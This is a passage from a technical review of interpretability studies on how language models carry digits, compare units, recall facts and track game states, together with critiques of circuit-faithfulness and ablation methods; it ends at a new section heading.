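| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The swaps are fairly specific but disruptive. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group lowered the average probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. The intended answer gained 31 of these points, other mixtures of the two results' digits gained 18, and answers that don't combine the two results gained the remaining 30. The groups are also large. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a layer belong to one of them, whereas Nikankin and colleagues kept most of the circuit's performance with 1.5%.

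The researchers based their idea that heuristics may be parts of digit circuits on neurons in these groups. One neuron in the hundreds group responds to results from 900 to 999, and one in the units group responds to even results. But the idea can't cover all heuristics, because a neuron for results between 150 and 180 depends on two digits, and one for multiples of 13 depends on all the digits.

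The researchers then tested whether the units group also held the carry. They again started from 347 + 231 = 578, but took the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units make 12. The answer should become 582 if the group held both the digit and the carry, or 572 if it held only the digit. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582. A similar test with the tens group also changed the digit without passing on the carry.

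The carry must therefore come from another part of the model, which the researchers did not identify. A size estimate like the one in Claude could supply the carry, since the estimate would already include the ten from 7 + 5.

The neurons in Gemma 2 9B are grouped differently. This model writes one digit at a time, starting with the hundreds digit. When it produces that digit, 70% to 90% of the neurons in each later layer belong to the hundreds group. The tens group is large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrinks, and there is no units group. The model therefore appears to use the tens column, but not the units, to produce the first digit.

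### Looking one digit ahead

A model that writes from left to right has to produce the first digit of a sum before any of the digits the carry depends on. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) reports that language models handle this by checking only the next column.

The tens digits are often enough to determine whether to carry a one into the hundreds. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so they carry a one whatever the units are, and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255, however, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit depends on the units. It is 3 if the units carry nothing and 4 if they carry a one. The units add up to 12, so the correct answer is 402, but a model that uses only the tens to predict the carry can't determine this. Baeumel and colleagues assume that it picks 3 or 4 at random and is right half the time.

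Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write numbers one digit at a time. Probes trained on their activations as the models choose the hundreds digit predicted the units digit of the result with less than 24% accuracy in every layer. Accuracy was notably higher for the tens digit, as the lookahead account predicts.

The account also predicts how often the first digit should be right. Two digits can add up to anything from 0 to 18, which makes 19 possible column sums, and only 9 is ambiguous:

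(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%

On 5,000 sums of three-digit numbers, Gemma got 97.1% of the first digits right without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one. Mistral got 94.6% without one and 97.5% with one.

The formula treats all 19 column sums as equally likely, which makes the match less impressive. Two digits can add up to 0 or 18 in only one way each, but they can add up to 9 in ten ways. If the digits are random, 10% of sums are ambiguous, and the predicted accuracy is 95%.

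A more direct test used sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The table gives the share of correct first digits:

| Tens column | Example | Lookahead account | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9, no carry from the units | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Below 9, carry from the units | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Above 9 | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
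| Exactly 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Exactly 9, no carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

The account is right about which sums are difficult but overstates how difficult they are. A habit of always carrying, or never carrying, could raise accuracy in one of the last two rows only by lowering it in the other. Both models were well above 50% in both rows, so they must get some information from the units column. Ambiguous sums are about twice as common as the formula assumes, but the models get them wrong only about half as often as it assumes, or less, so the two inaccuracies largely cancel out in the overall figure of 97.4%.

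With more numbers to add, the carry can be larger than one and more column sums become ambiguous. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. The formula predicts that the first digit will be right 92.8% of the time for three numbers, 87.8% for four and only 54.0% for eleven. With a worked example in the prompt, Mistral and Gemma matched the predicted accuracy closely, but fell somewhat below it when adding eight or more numbers.

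Carries may not be the only problem in longer sums. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, on problems such as 75 + 16 − 48. The model got at most 12% of them right. The researchers applied the logit lens after each attention layer, and in 62% of cases no more than one of the three numbers appeared as the top prediction at the end of the prompt. The model may have lacked some of the inputs, or they may have been present in a form the logit lens doesn't show, since often only one of the two numbers appeared in simple additions too, which this model handles well.

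Llama 3 8B was also in the lookahead study. On three-digit sums, it got the first digit right at least 99% of the time in all five sets, including those where the tens make 9. Whatever supplies the carry works well when the whole answer fits into one token. The researchers then gave the model six-digit numbers, which it reads and writes as two tokens of three digits each. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds and changes the last digit of the first token. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in sums like this, although the model did well when the carry came directly from the hundreds.

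### The carry as a continuous quantity

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model estimates the carry from all the columns to the right, but not very precisely. This would explain why Mistral and Gemma still make errors on sums like 147 + 255, but do better than the coin toss expected if they ignored the units completely.

They define a quantity called the carry potential, Φ, for each column. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, then:

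Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The hundreds column therefore has a carry potential of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry of 1. The hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the sum is 651. You can also get 1.51 by adding everything to the right of the hundreds column, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and dividing by 100.

Wen and colleagues suppose that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise and that the model then rounds it down. At 1.51, the noise would have to shift the estimate by about half a unit to change the carry. At 1.02, a shift of −0.03 is enough to turn a carry of 1 into 0. The noise then changes the carry by exactly one, and the digit with it. This explains why off-by-one errors are so common. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of an error is:

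P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Here δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. One term covers missed carries and the other covers carries the model wrongly adds.

The test used Qwen3-4B and 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. The model writes one digit at a time, and it was stopped at its first mistake so that one error couldn't cause others. The error rate was lowest when the carry potential was midway between two whole numbers and rose steeply near 1 and 2. The formula fitted this pattern with an R² of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average error rate. The best-fitting value of σ was about 0.05.

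The fit covers only off-by-one errors, which made up 657 of the 705 errors at the digit position that Wen and colleagues studied most closely. In one sum of three 12-digit numbers, the correct total is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The first wrong digit is in the millions column. The parts of the three numbers to the right of that column add up to 899,060, so the carry potential was 0.899 and the model should not have carried a one, but it did.

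The noise account can also explain why Mistral and Gemma did better than a coin toss. The next table applies it to sums of two numbers, with σ = 0.05 taken from Qwen3-4B purely for illustration:

| Sum | Tens add up to | Carry potential | Errors if the model looks one digit ahead | Errors if the estimate is noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 13 | 1.40 | 0% | 0% |
| 140 + 250 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
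| 256 + 142 | 9 | 0.98 | 50% | 34% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 149 + 259 | 9 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |

If the tens add up to 9 and the units digits are random, this calculation gives an average accuracy of about 73%. Mistral's measured accuracy was 71% to 77% and Gemma's was 81% to 86%, so the noise account's prediction is much closer than the lookahead account's 50%. Comparing error rates across different units digits would be a better test, because one-digit lookahead predicts the same error rate for all of the last four sums.

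### Inside the model, between two digits

Wen and colleagues also looked for the carry potential in the model's activations. In the last layer, the vectors form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write. Within each cluster, the vectors separate again by the carry the column received. For example, the vectors for a 4 from a column sum of 3 and a carry of 1 are separate from those for a 4 from a column sum of 4 and no carry. The vectors for most wrong answers lie in the sparse regions between clusters.

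To test whether position matters, Wen and colleagues pushed individual vectors along the line from "4 with a carry of 1" to "5 with a carry of 2". In one sum, the carry potential was 1.96 and the model had wrongly written 5 instead of 4. A push of 0.1 toward the lower carry corrected it. In another, the carry potential was 2.00 and the model had wrongly written 4. A push of 0.3 in the other direction corrected that error. Two correct answers further from the boundary changed only after pushes of about 0.5. The order of these push sizes matches what the account predicts, but these are four selected examples on one line. The researchers did not trace how the model computes the carry potential.

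Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern of errors, with R² values of about 0.7. The noise grew with the number of addends, from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even a carry potential of 1.5 is only two standard deviations from a wrong carry, so any sum of five numbers can go wrong.

In 2023, Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez analysed a much smaller network, a one-layer transformer that they had trained only on addition. It handled the digits in parallel and also failed on rare sums in which a carry has to pass through several columns. Its circuit accounts for these failures. In 4,445 + 5,555, for example, the hundreds and the tens each make 9 and the units make 10, so the carry potential of the thousands column is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01, which is exactly 1.

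Wen and colleagues examined later networks of this kind. In an incompletely trained one, errors again peaked near whole numbers, while in a fully trained one, the ten clusters were more clearly separated. Training on a single task can apparently sharpen the boundary between one carry and the next, but the comparison doesn't show whether more training would do the same for a general language model.

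### Correcting a digit from the inside

If noise in the carry causes most errors, the column sum should usually be intact when the model writes a wrong digit. Wen and colleagues used this to correct the model's answers. They trained one probe to read the last digit of the column sum from the final layer and another to estimate the carry potential. They kept the digit the model was about to write if it fit the column sum and a plausible carry, and replaced it otherwise.

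Suppose the column sum is 3 and the estimated carry potential is 1.5, so the digit should be 4. If the model is about to write 5, which would require a carry of 2, the method changes it to 4. If the estimate is 1.96 instead, a carry of 2 is plausible and the method keeps the 5.

With a tolerance of 0.1 around the estimated carry potential, the share of correct digits rose from 86.26% to 89.56%, and the share of correct sums rose from 28.1% to 32.4%. The method corrected 30% of the wrong digits and kept 98% of the right ones. Without the tolerance, it corrected 44% of the wrong digits but made so many right ones wrong that only 23.2% of sums were correct.

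In a separate test without tolerance, the researchers replaced one of the two probes with the true value. They got 96.0% of digits correct with the true carry and an estimated column sum, but only 90.5% with the true column sum and an estimated carry, which supports the idea that the carry is the main source of error.

The corrections are weaker evidence about the model. The probes have two hidden layers, so they may do some of the arithmetic themselves. A probe trained directly to predict the right digit did almost as well as the method on Qwen3-4B, with 89.13% of digits correct, and better on Qwen3-8B. The method's small advantage on Qwen3-4B therefore doesn't show that the model stores a column sum and a carry separately.

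### Multiplication fails differently

Multiplying two numbers on paper ends with an addition, so the same account might also cover multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested this in *Close enough?* with 16,991 multiplications and five small models, including Qwen3.5-2B.

For products of two-digit numbers, they found no peaks near whole numbers, and the noise formula fitted Qwen3.5-2B's errors worse than a flat line would (R² = −1.74). One reason may be that the carry potential is much larger and more variable. In 99 × 99, the tens column contains two products of 9 × 9 and adds up to 162, while the units column contains 81. The hundreds column has a carry potential of 16.2 + 0.81 = 17.01, compared with less than 3 in a sum of three numbers.

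Carries still matter in multiplication, since the models did better on problems without any, but most of the errors don't look like wrong carries. Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and 92.7% of those wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit. If the correct digit is 4, for example, the wrong digit tends to be 0, 2, 6 or 8. Only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity, so choosing among them at random would give 44.4%.

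At most 7.3% of these wrong tens digits can be off by one, because an off-by-one error always changes parity. A small error in the carry is therefore not the usual cause. In the highest columns of large products, however, off-by-one errors make up most of the wrong digits, with 64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column, though far fewer problems have digits there.

The parity effect does not appear in every language model. It was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. The last two got less than 30% of the problems right, so many of their digits may have been guesses. But low accuracy alone doesn't remove the effect. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of three-digit numbers right, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the right parity.

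Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents parity more robustly than the exact digit, in line with the Fourier features found in other models. They observed only the model's answers, so this remains a hypothesis. A wave with period 2 over the whole product would determine the parity of the units digit, but the parity of the tens digit depends on the remainder after division by 20. To represent that, the model would need either a wave with period 20, like the one Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, or a separate code for the tens digit. Bolton and colleagues propose to look for such a code with probes, and to patch activations between problems whose answers differ in parity.

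## Heuristics in word problems, unit comparisons, facts and games

Most of the experiments so far used prompts that contain only numerals and an operator. Language models also do arithmetic inside sentences and programs, and most of their tasks aren't arithmetic. If they generally reach answers by adding up many partial rules, researchers should find the same pattern in other tasks.

### One problem in three formats

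The way a problem is written can decide whether a model solves it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested three Llama models on 2,520 multiplications with answers below 1,000. Each problem appeared in symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | Symbols | Code | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
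| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

All three models did best in the code format. The researchers wanted to know whether a model uses different neurons for each format or the same neurons with different activations. They focused on the later layers of Llama-3-8B at the end of the prompt, where Nikankin and colleagues had found the heuristic neurons. They used patching to rank the neurons for each format, then kept those that ranked near the top in all three formats. This left between 733 and 803 neurons for each operation.

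The researchers ran two ablations to test whether these neurons matter. They first kept only the shared neurons and set all other neurons in the later layers to their average activations. Faithfulness for addition and subtraction stayed close to that of the full model. When they instead set only the shared neurons to their average activations, faithfulness fell rapidly, while doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Both tests left attention and the earlier layers intact, so they don't show how the model works out from a sentence which numbers to use, or whether to add or multiply them.

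The researchers then tried to repair wrong answers. When the model solved a problem such as 24 × 13 in code but not in symbols, they ran the code version, saved the activations of the shared neurons at the last token, and copied them into the run on the symbols. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying from word problems worked about as well. For division, copying from word problems corrected about 90% of the failures, but the results from code varied more. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

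The researchers conclude that the failures arise mainly from the activations of a shared circuit, not from the use of different circuits. The repairs are weaker evidence for this than the percentages make them seem. Many of the copied neurons directly promote the answer, so in this example copying them would add support for 312 to the failed run. That could correct the answer whatever had gone wrong, even if attention had brought the wrong number to the end of the prompt. The comparison with random neurons shows only that an arbitrary disturbance doesn't have the same effect. The researchers also copied activations from problems with different numbers, but they don't discuss the results of that test.

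It is also unclear whether a shared neuron follows the same rule in every format. The researchers labelled each neuron separately in the three formats, using the overlap test of Nikankin and colleagues. On average, only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same set of labels in all three. To find out how often this would happen by chance, the researchers shuffled the labels among the neurons:

| Operation | Same labels in all formats | After shuffling |
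|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

The agreement is far above chance, and many of the other neurons had partly matching labels. For example, a neuron with two labels in symbols and the same two plus a third in code has an overlap of two-thirds. The overlap between two formats averaged 0.75, where 1 means identical labels. But for multiplication, shuffled labels gave an overlap of 0.57, compared with 0.76 for the real ones.

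The labels are also broad, recording that a neuron responds to a range of results but not which range. A neuron that responded to results from 150 to 180 in problems written in symbols and from 400 to 430 in word problems would count as a perfect match. The evidence is therefore good that the same neurons produce the answer in all three formats, but weaker that each neuron follows the same rule in all of them.

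### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Comparing two lengths requires both the numerals and the units. Sasaki and colleagues measure how close such a comparison is with the quantity margin, where r is a numeral and s the size of its unit in, for example, metres:

quantity margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

The first bracket is the number difference and the second is the unit difference. If the margin is positive, the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is −0.04, as in the earlier calculation.

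Qwen3-4B-Base answered every question correctly when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other (a margin between 1 and 2). Its accuracy fell to 75% when the larger quantity was at most 1.6 times the smaller (a margin between 0 and 0.2). Six other models showed the same decline. A model that converted both quantities to metres imprecisely could also fail on close comparisons, so Sasaki and colleagues asked what the model's preferences depend on.

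They considered two simple cues. The number cue favours the quantity with the larger numeral, and the unit cue favours the one with the larger unit:

| Comparison | Number cue | Unit cue | Margin | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m or 2 cm | 5 m | 5 m | 2.40 | 5 m |
| 110 cm or 1.2 m | 110 cm | 1.2 m | −0.04 | 1.2 m |
| 130 cm or 1.2 m | 130 cm | 1.2 m | 0.03 | 130 cm |

The cues agree about 5 m and 2 cm. In the other two rows they conflict in the same way, but the correct answers differ. A model that used only the direction of each cue would get one of them wrong.

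Sasaki and colleagues measured the model's preference as the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two possible answers. They then fitted regressions that predict this preference from different kinds of information. The table gives the share of variance that each regression explained for metric lengths, over all comparisons and over those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2:

| Information in the regression | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
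|---|---|---|
| Quantity margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Number and unit differences | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Direction of the number and unit cues | 81.7% | 76.3% |

The 2.2% alone would be weak evidence, because a model that compared perfectly might switch its preference abruptly when the margin crosses zero, which a straight-line fit would miss. Sasaki and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with S-shaped functions. The margin then explained more than the cues did over all comparisons, but it still explained little over the close ones.

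The overall 76.3% is also consistent with two explanations. When two metric lengths with different units are this close, the cues always conflict. If the cues had equal weight, they would cancel and the regression would predict no preference. Its success therefore means that one cue outweighs the other, or that much of the variation comes from pairs with the same unit, where the number cue alone gives the right answer.

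Simpler features of the numerals don't account for the result, since regressions on the first digit or the number of digits explained at most 18.6% of the variance over close comparisons.

Sasaki and colleagues also used distributed alignment search to look for the number difference and the unit difference inside the model. They copied each from a separate prompt into a third. For example, the number difference in "800 m or 2 m" is 2.60, and the unit difference in "3 cm or 5 m" is −2. The sum is 0.60, so the model should choose the first quantity whatever the third prompt contains. Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer in 89% of such interventions, averaged over three layers. When they instead searched for the two quantities on a common scale, the figure was 81%. With random directions, or with the two sources exchanged, it was close to the 50% expected by chance.

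These interventions are good evidence that the model represents the two differences, but they don't show that it combines them inexactly. The predictions came from adding the full differences with equal weight, which is the correct rule. The evidence for inexact combination comes from the errors and the regressions. The 81% also suggests that the model represents the quantities on a common scale to some extent, which fits Sasaki and colleagues' caveat that it may compute the exact answer as well.

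A model that writes out its reasoning can instead convert the lengths to the same unit before comparing them. When Sasaki and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Thinking to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and answered correctly.

### Facts as sums

To complete "The Colosseum is in the country of", a model has to use what it has learned about the Colosseum and give a country. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that Pythia-2.8B does this by adding separate contributions to the scores of possible next words. Some attention heads read mainly from the subject, "The Colosseum", and raise the scores of words associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others read mainly from the relation, "is in the country of", and raise the scores of many countries, such as Italy and Spain, so both groups raise Italy's score.

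Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if it meets three conditions. Several components must independently raise the logit of the correct answer. They must favour different sets of answers, which excludes identical components that merely add confidence. And their sum must favour the correct answer even if single components prefer another one. They illustrate this with a test for whether a number is divisible by 6:

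score = (1 if divisible by 2) + (1 if divisible by 3) − 1.5

A positive score means yes. The number 12 scores 0.5, while 8 and 9 score −0.5 and 7 scores −1.5. Each rule alone would accept wrong numbers, but the sum gives the right answer for every whole number.

Chughtai and colleagues used the logit lens to estimate how much each head contributes to the correct answer. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads from, so they could also calculate how much of that contribution came from the subject and how much from the relation. They called it a subject head if the subject contributed more than ten times as much as the relation, and a relation head in the reverse case. Many heads were mixed. The MLP layers at the end of the prompt also raised the scores of many answers of the requested kind, without favouring the correct one.

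Some subject heads contribute irrelevant answers. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raises the score of "basketball". Such contributions show up in the model's final ranking. For the Colosseum prompt, the three highest-ranked answers were Italy, Albania (which fits only the relation) and Rome (which fits only the subject).

Chughtai and colleagues suspect that models develop this arrangement because several short circuits are easier to learn than one long one. Small contributions to wrong answers also do little harm, because converting logits to probabilities exaggerates the differences between them. If Italy's logit is 5 higher than Rome's, Italy is about 150 times as probable.

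The resemblance to arithmetic is close but incomplete. A relation head that favours all countries works like a neuron that favours all results from 150 to 180, because both narrow down the answer without determining it. The subject heads, however, rely on memorised facts about the Colosseum. The study covers only 106 prompts across ten relations and doesn't measure how much each mechanism matters. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

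### A shortcut inside a longer procedure

Some tasks require a model to track a situation that changes step by step. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models that track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. They trained some models from scratch and fine-tuned others that had been pretrained on general text.

One shortcut for this task uses parity. Any rearrangement can be made through a series of swaps, and its parity is odd or even depending on how many swaps it takes. Suppose the row starts as ABC. Swapping the first two objects gives BAC, moving the first object to the end gives ACB, and swapping the first two again gives CAB. The first and last moves are odd, and the middle one is even because it takes two swaps. Two odd moves and one even move make the whole sequence even, so the result must be ABC, BCA or CAB.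 Parity rules out the other three of the six possible orders, but it doesn't distinguish among these three.

The models that Li and colleagues examined learned one of two methods. One combines neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs of pairs, doubling the group size with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. This works because the grouping doesn't affect the result, as long as the moves stay in order. The other method computes the parity of the whole sequence in the early layers, then finds the rest of the answer by a similar grouping.

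Several tests distinguish models that use the parity shortcut from models that don't. In one model that used it, an attention head in an early layer attended more to odd moves than to even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In models without the shortcut, the highest figure was about 6%. Patching activations from an original sequence into the middle layers of a parity model could recover part of the original answer while leaving its parity wrong.

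Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. Models without the shortcut generally handled longer sequences. In the parity models, parity stayed correct at lengths where the full answer was wrong. Li and colleagues think that these models compute the rest of the answer by a brittle method, perhaps based on heuristics or memorisation.

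The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each method. Pythia models usually learned the parity method when trained from scratch, but not when they had first trained on general text. Training on parity alone before the main task led models to use the parity method, including pretrained Pythia models that otherwise would not have used it.

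Parity is a heuristic in that it can't solve the task alone. But it is only one rule, and the grouping has to follow the order of the layers, so the combination isn't a bag of heuristics. Li and colleagues caution that their results are consistent with models using these methods but don't prove it, and they don't know whether models use the same methods to follow situations in ordinary text.

A similar order appears when general-purpose models solve logic problems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not", and averaged out the activations for one part of the prompt at a time. The facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order held in all four models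 and when the expression came before the facts.

Chen and colleagues analysed a pair of prompts with opposite answers only if the model answered both correctly. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 38% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the correct answers they analysed may have been guesses. The fixed order of the stages is hard to reconcile with a completely unordered bag of heuristics, but each stage could still consist of many small rules.

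### Rules for squares on an Othello board

OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on random sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. More than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. In Othello, a player can place a piece on an empty square if a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces leads from that square to one of the player's own pieces. The opponent's pieces in that line then change sides. OthelloGPT receives only the list of moves, so it has to infer who owns each square to determine which moves are legal.

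One neuron helps track ownership along the row from A4 to D4. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is correct if A4 has captured the two pieces next to it. If the opponent instead played A4 to capture pieces on a diagonal, the row doesn't change, so the neuron wrongly marks any of the player's pieces on B4 or C4 as the opponent's, and later layers have to correct the error. The rule applies only to these squares, so the model needs other neurons for the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

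*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces this rule in detail and suggests that the model tracks the whole board with many similar rules, though this hypothesis remains unconfirmed. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) proposed and then disproved a theory of how the MLP layers determine which pieces change sides. Maar considers this mild evidence that individual neurons do not carry out interpretable rules.

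The evidence is better for neurons that detect legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. A typical rule might be "C0 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E2 is mine". These squares lie on one diagonal, so the pattern makes C0 a legal move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

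To test whether the model uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, such as a diagonal and a row, that each make a move there legal. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero. They then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with control positions where only the other one did:

| Probability of the legal move | Target pattern | Control pattern |
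|---|---|---|
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% |

The damage was clearly greater for the pattern that the neurons should detect. But in 71% of the target positions, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues infer that the model has other ways to predict these moves. The effect was also less specific for the 12 squares around the centre. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 did not fit a tree well, either because they don't follow rules or because their rules need more than four questions.

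A neuron that detects legal moves differs from most arithmetic heuristics because its pattern alone guarantees that a move is legal. If C0 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E2 is the player's, then C0 is a legal move regardless of the rest of the board. There are only about a thousand such patterns, so a complete set of neurons would identify exactly the legal moves, provided the model represents the board correctly. The rule for A4 is a heuristic in the stricter sense, because it can be wrong even when its conditions hold.

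### Same pattern or same name

Llama-3-8B uses many of the same neurons for word problems and code as for arithmetic, so these tasks share the arithmetic pattern most directly. In factual recall, independent contributions also add up to the right answer, but they come mainly from attention heads, some of which retrieve stored facts. OthelloGPT has neurons with recognisable rules, as in arithmetic, but the rules for legal moves work as alternatives and apply only after the model has reconstructed the board.

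The unit comparisons resemble arithmetic less than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. Sasaki and colleagues haven't traced the cues they identified to individual neurons. The state-tracking models share little with the arithmetic models beyond the word "heuristic", which in state tracking refers to a single shortcut within an ordered procedure.

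## How far a mechanistic explanation can be trusted

Comparing mechanisms across tasks only makes sense if each is described correctly. To describe them, researchers had to choose which prompts to study, how to switch off parts of a model and which rules to look for. Several of these choices affect the results.

### A circuit for correct answers

Nikankin and colleagues looked for circuits using only correctly answered problems, so the circuit describes how the model succeeds.

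Studying only correct answers is a serious problem when a model rarely succeeds, as with Pythia-6.9B, which gets 4% of subtraction problems right. A model that could only estimate the size of the answer, then picked one of the 25 nearest numbers at random, would be right just as often. Researchers who studied only its lucky guesses would find neurons that favour the right range and might conclude that these neurons explain how it subtracts.

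Llama3-8B gets 96% of subtractions right, so guessing can't explain its success. When it fails, the heuristic neurons still promote the correct answer almost as strongly as when it succeeds, which is some evidence that it doesn't switch to another mechanism.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

The circuit's faithfulness of 0.96 isn't its share of correct answers, and such scores also depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested this dependence on a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The team that discovered the circuit had measured how far the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one, and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's difference. When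 Miller and colleagues varied the test, for example by ablating single connections instead of whole components, some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

Even the order of averaging affects how well a circuit appears to match the full model. Suppose the right name leads by 4 in one sentence and by 1 in another in the full model, and the circuit alone gives a lead of 2 in both. Adding up the leads first gives 4 out of 5, or 80%. Averaging the percentages for each sentence, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores varied widely between sentences, so its average was good even though it didn't match the model on many of them.

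The scores differ partly because the ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose program is known exactly. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection seems irrelevant if its signal is replaced with the one from another input, since nothing changes, but setting the signal to zero breaks the program. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only together with the ablation that produced it. Nikankin and colleagues replaced activations with their averages over arithmetic prompts, so their score of 0.96 applies to how the model finds the answer once it is already doing arithmetic.

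A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on whether the test keeps whole components or only selected connections between them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Nikankin and colleagues test whole components, which is appropriate because their claims are about components. But their test leaves all connections between the selected neurons intact, so it can't show that the heuristics work independently of one another.

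### Damage from unnatural activations

Setting neurons to zero can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right option's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. This looks like good evidence that the selected neurons help to recall capitals.

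Yavuz then replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, and the lead barely changed. The activations were almost the same for every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically stayed within 0.12 of their average. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, but there is no evidence that it contains anything about Paris.

Nikankin and colleagues also set neurons to zero, but accuracy usually fell more on problems that fit the removed heuristic than on others. Removing a constant signal should lower accuracy on both groups about equally, so this difference is better evidence for the labels than the fall alone. Replacing the activations with values from problems that don't fit the heuristic would be a cleaner test.

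### Labels that fit too easily

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their heuristic types may impose human categories on the model. They also tested many rules, including 83 possible remainder rules for each input and for the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that a larger set of possible explanations makes it more likely that a false one fits the data.

For some broad rules, the 60% threshold is barely above chance. A random ranking would overlap by about 56% with the list for "the second number is 100 or less", so a neuron with a slight preference for small second numbers could get that label. A label can also depend on the numbers tested, which went only up to 300. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) analyses this dependence on the chosen inputs mathematically.

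Neurons are much less likely to match narrower labels, such as results from 150 to 180, by accident, and the ablations provide further support. The claim that 91% of the neurons follow recognisable rules is less well supported than the claim that many of them do. The 91% figure would be easier to judge if researchers also labelled neurons that have little effect on arithmetic and reported how many of those matched a rule.

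### 45,543 explanations of one small network

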